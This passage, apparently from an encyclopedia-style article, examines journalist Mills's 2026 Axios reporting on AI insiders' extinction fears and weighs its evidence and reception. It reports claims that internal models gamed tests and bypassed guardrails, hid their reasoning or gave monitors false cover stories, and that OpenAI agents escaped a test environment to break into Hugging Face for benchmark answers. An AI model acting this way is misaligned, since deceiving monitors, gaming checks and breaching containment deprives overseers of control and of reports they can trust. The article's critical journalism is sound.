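Mills shares a credit with Curi and Fried in Axios' September 9 item *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had resigned and written on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives were more frightened in private than they appeared in the press.

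Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

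Hubinger's number is a personal judgment, not a calculation. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of AI. The survey set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate, which covers only ten years, is more pessimistic.

The Axios item also addressed critics who say that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Axios answered that its reporters had talked with dozens of insiders for months and found them increasingly spooked. It argued that dismissing these people would be "reckless" because they see models that the public can't.

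That is a good reply to the charge of insincerity. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as advertising, since he told other researchers to consider following him. But sincere warnings could still be wrong, and Axios had no independent way to check them. In a note in the same item, Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei conceded that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

The critics make different arguments. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. From the left, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raised an objection that could be true even if every warning is sincere: talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers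 and military AI while executives get rich.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made a complaint that is easier to test, that technology companies often ask for one thing in public and pay lobbyists to seek the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores appears in a longer Axios story, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which Mills and her colleagues probably also wrote, since it describes the companies' dilemma in nearly the same words as the item credited to them.

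### The November 24 scoop

Mills's most widely noticed story on the subject, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), appeared on November 24 under her byline alone. Citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, she reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Internal models are ones a company has trained and uses or tests itself but has not offered to the public. Axios AM led with the story, and Allen (2026) said in *AI employees sound alarm* that Mills had done the interviews.

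The first reason Mills gave for caring about this problem was that it could slow the AI boom. If a company can't release its best model, it can't sell full access to it, which matters to the investors she used to write for.

Mills's sources told her that recent advances in reasoning had shocked researchers and made the models difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Mills added that the models had not yet far surpassed humans in virtually every field, a threshold AI leaders have long predicted they would reach.

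Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and earns a score, called a reward, for passing a test. Training reinforces whatever behavior raised the score. If a coding model can pass either by writing a working program or by tampering with the test, both earn the same reward, and a more capable model can find more ways to tamper. Mills wrote that such cheating can include bypassing safety guardrails.

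The other worry concerns the reasoning that developers have had models write out before answering, so that a person or another program can catch a plan to break the rules. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models show less of this reasoning, and that some had hidden it entirely or produced a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The cover story is worse because a monitor can notice when reasoning is missing, but a convincing false account gives no sign of a problem.

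The two problems can also make each other worse. If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

Insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated keeping future frontier models inside the companies and selling narrower products built on them, such as products for science or business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already limited access in this way when they first released their most capable models for cybersecurity.

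Keeping a model internal would stop outsiders from misusing it but would do little if its own developers couldn't control it. Over the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills noted that unreleased models were responsible.

Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility began in training and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also mentioned delays to a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In Mills's report, neither company disputed the sources' account or confirmed the specific claims about hidden reasoning or failed containment.

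### How far the evidence goes

Mills's two dozen sources are a large number for a story of this kind, and they had good reason to stay anonymous because they were criticizing their employers. Multiple employees told her that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If the sources spoke independently, their agreement is good evidence that the worry exists and that people at the companies are arguing about it.

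It is weaker evidence for the word "many", because OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people between them, and those who talk to a reporter about safety are more likely than their colleagues to be worried. Some of the sources also worked outside the companies. A July letter described by Nolan is a better measure of how far the concern has spread. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs used it to ask for tools to slow automated AI development, though they did not say that particular models were unfit for release.

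Anonymous interviews are least useful as evidence of what the models did. Mills named no model and gave no test results, so readers can't tell whether a false cover story turned up once in a million trials or once in ten, or whether testers had set out to provoke it. She quoted only one source directly, a researcher who said that if companies keep making models much smarter, the models will be able to trick people successfully. That is a prediction about future models, and a person could believe it without thinking that today's models are out of control.

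Much of the story does have support on the record, some of it from people with more authority than an unnamed employee:

- **The hidden models are stronger.** An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.
- **Models cheat to score well.** The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test.
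- **Monitoring is getting harder.** OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters so in September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company acknowledged that its public model GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said this was unintentional.
- **The control problem is unsolved.** Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

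The claim about cover stories has the least support. Leeman (2026) reported in *Open AI Admits to List of 'Concerning' Behaviors in Tech* that OpenAI had published a list of "concerning model behavior" that included concealing information. That makes the claim more believable, but a model can conceal information without inventing false reasoning. Mills's heading, "They know they're being watched", also goes a little further than her text, which describes what the models wrote but gives no separate evidence that they could tell when someone was monitoring them.

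Under a heading about the threat, Mills quoted Sam Altman's public statement that a proposal by Pachocki for industry-wide limits was the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Altman's praise for the proposal doesn't show that he shared the employees' view of the models, although the quotation's placement suggests he did.

The story is convincing as a report of what some insiders believe. Readers who had followed Pachocki and Hubinger in September would have found its general picture familiar. It mainly added the number of people willing to say such things privately, the argument over keeping models internal, and the distrust of executives.

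### Reception

Other outlets quickly repeated the story, but they relied on Axios and added no sources of their own inside the companies. Some also made its claims stronger. Mills wrote that the companies had "struggled" to make the models safe enough for release, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), from the celebrity news site TMZ, said they had been unable to. Mills reported a fear that executives would choose profits over safety. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* turned this into an accusation that executives were already putting the technology race first.

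AI researchers do not appear to have published any detailed criticism of the story. A reader commenting on *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), on the technology discussion site Slashdot, raised the hype objection again and wondered whether the labs were reusing a sales line about the next model being too amazing to release. That explanation fits badly with employees complaining about their own bosses, though a lab might still benefit from the impression that its models are powerful.

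Politicians took the warnings at face value. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026). What the reporting most lacks is testimony from named people, especially with test results.

The next day, Mills (2026) collected reactions from four senators in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development. Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen urged Congress to act immediately. In February, Axios had said that Congress was paying hardly any attention to the subject.

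Another story Mills published on November 25 drew the strongest objection. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) covered a dispute over whether people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X that he did not believe humans should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. Mills reported his denial that afternoon in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

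The denial and the story may both be accurate. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), the story described views held by some people inside Anthropic. Amodei was speaking about his own views. But a headline about an "Anthropic vision" encourages readers to attribute those views to the company and its chief executive. Amodei, for his part, had not addressed his own earlier remarks on the topic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

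The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic had any such vision. He wrote that critics accuse the company of planning to hand power to AI, but that "The Plan is No Plan" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*). He did not find this reassuring, because a company that builds superintelligence without a plan might end up handing over power anyway.

By December 3, Amodei had published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the essay set out five parts that Amodei thought AI legislation needed and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own toward the same ends.

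There is no evidence that Mills's story pushed Anthropic into those steps, although the timing might suggest it. The pretraining delays that the company's spokesperson mentioned to her, at least, came before she published.

### "Just believe them"

Less than a minute after Mills's story went online, Axios published "When reality shouts", a column by VandeHei and Allen. It ran second in that morning's Axios AM, directly below hers. The column told the media, the White House and Congress to believe the people building AI when they say they have made something they don't understand and may soon be unable to control. It called for Congress to make AI its only short-term priority, for safety standards that outsiders can verify, and for more honesty with the public.

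Mills's story includes none of that advice and ends with the option of keeping the strongest models inside the companies. The column also changed her findings slightly. It described "about two dozen researchers inside these companies", but Mills had more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, and she did not say that all were researchers. For this reporting, the column linked to an earlier column about cyberattacks instead of her story.

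Some of the columnists' other evidence was poor. They pointed to near-daily glitches at airports and banks as a sign of the danger. But two days earlier, VandeHei and Allen had written in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (2026) that most of these failures seemed to come from organizations trying to secure their systems against future attacks. Rushed repairs are a problem caused by AI, but they don't show that anyone has lost control of it.

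In September the same two men had called such warnings impossible to validate. By November they had heard from more people and the public statements had become blunter, but the companies still hadn't published the tests that would let outsiders judge the strongest models. Mills's reporting gives good reason to believe the insiders are sincere, but readers of the column were asked to accept that they are also right.

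### Mills's own view of the risk

Mills does not appear to have said publicly how dangerous she thinks AI is, or whether companies should stop training new models. She comes closest in the November 24 story, which calls the prospect of containing a superhuman AI "a terrifying threshold" and introduces each technical problem with the label "Why it's scary", without attributing either judgment to a source. The wording suggests that she takes the warnings seriously, but it also fits Axios's habit of briefly telling readers why they should care.

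The September remark that it would be "reckless" to ignore insiders is no clearer a guide to Mills's own view. It used "we" and appeared in an item that credited three reporters and included a note from Allen and VandeHei, so any of the five could have written it.
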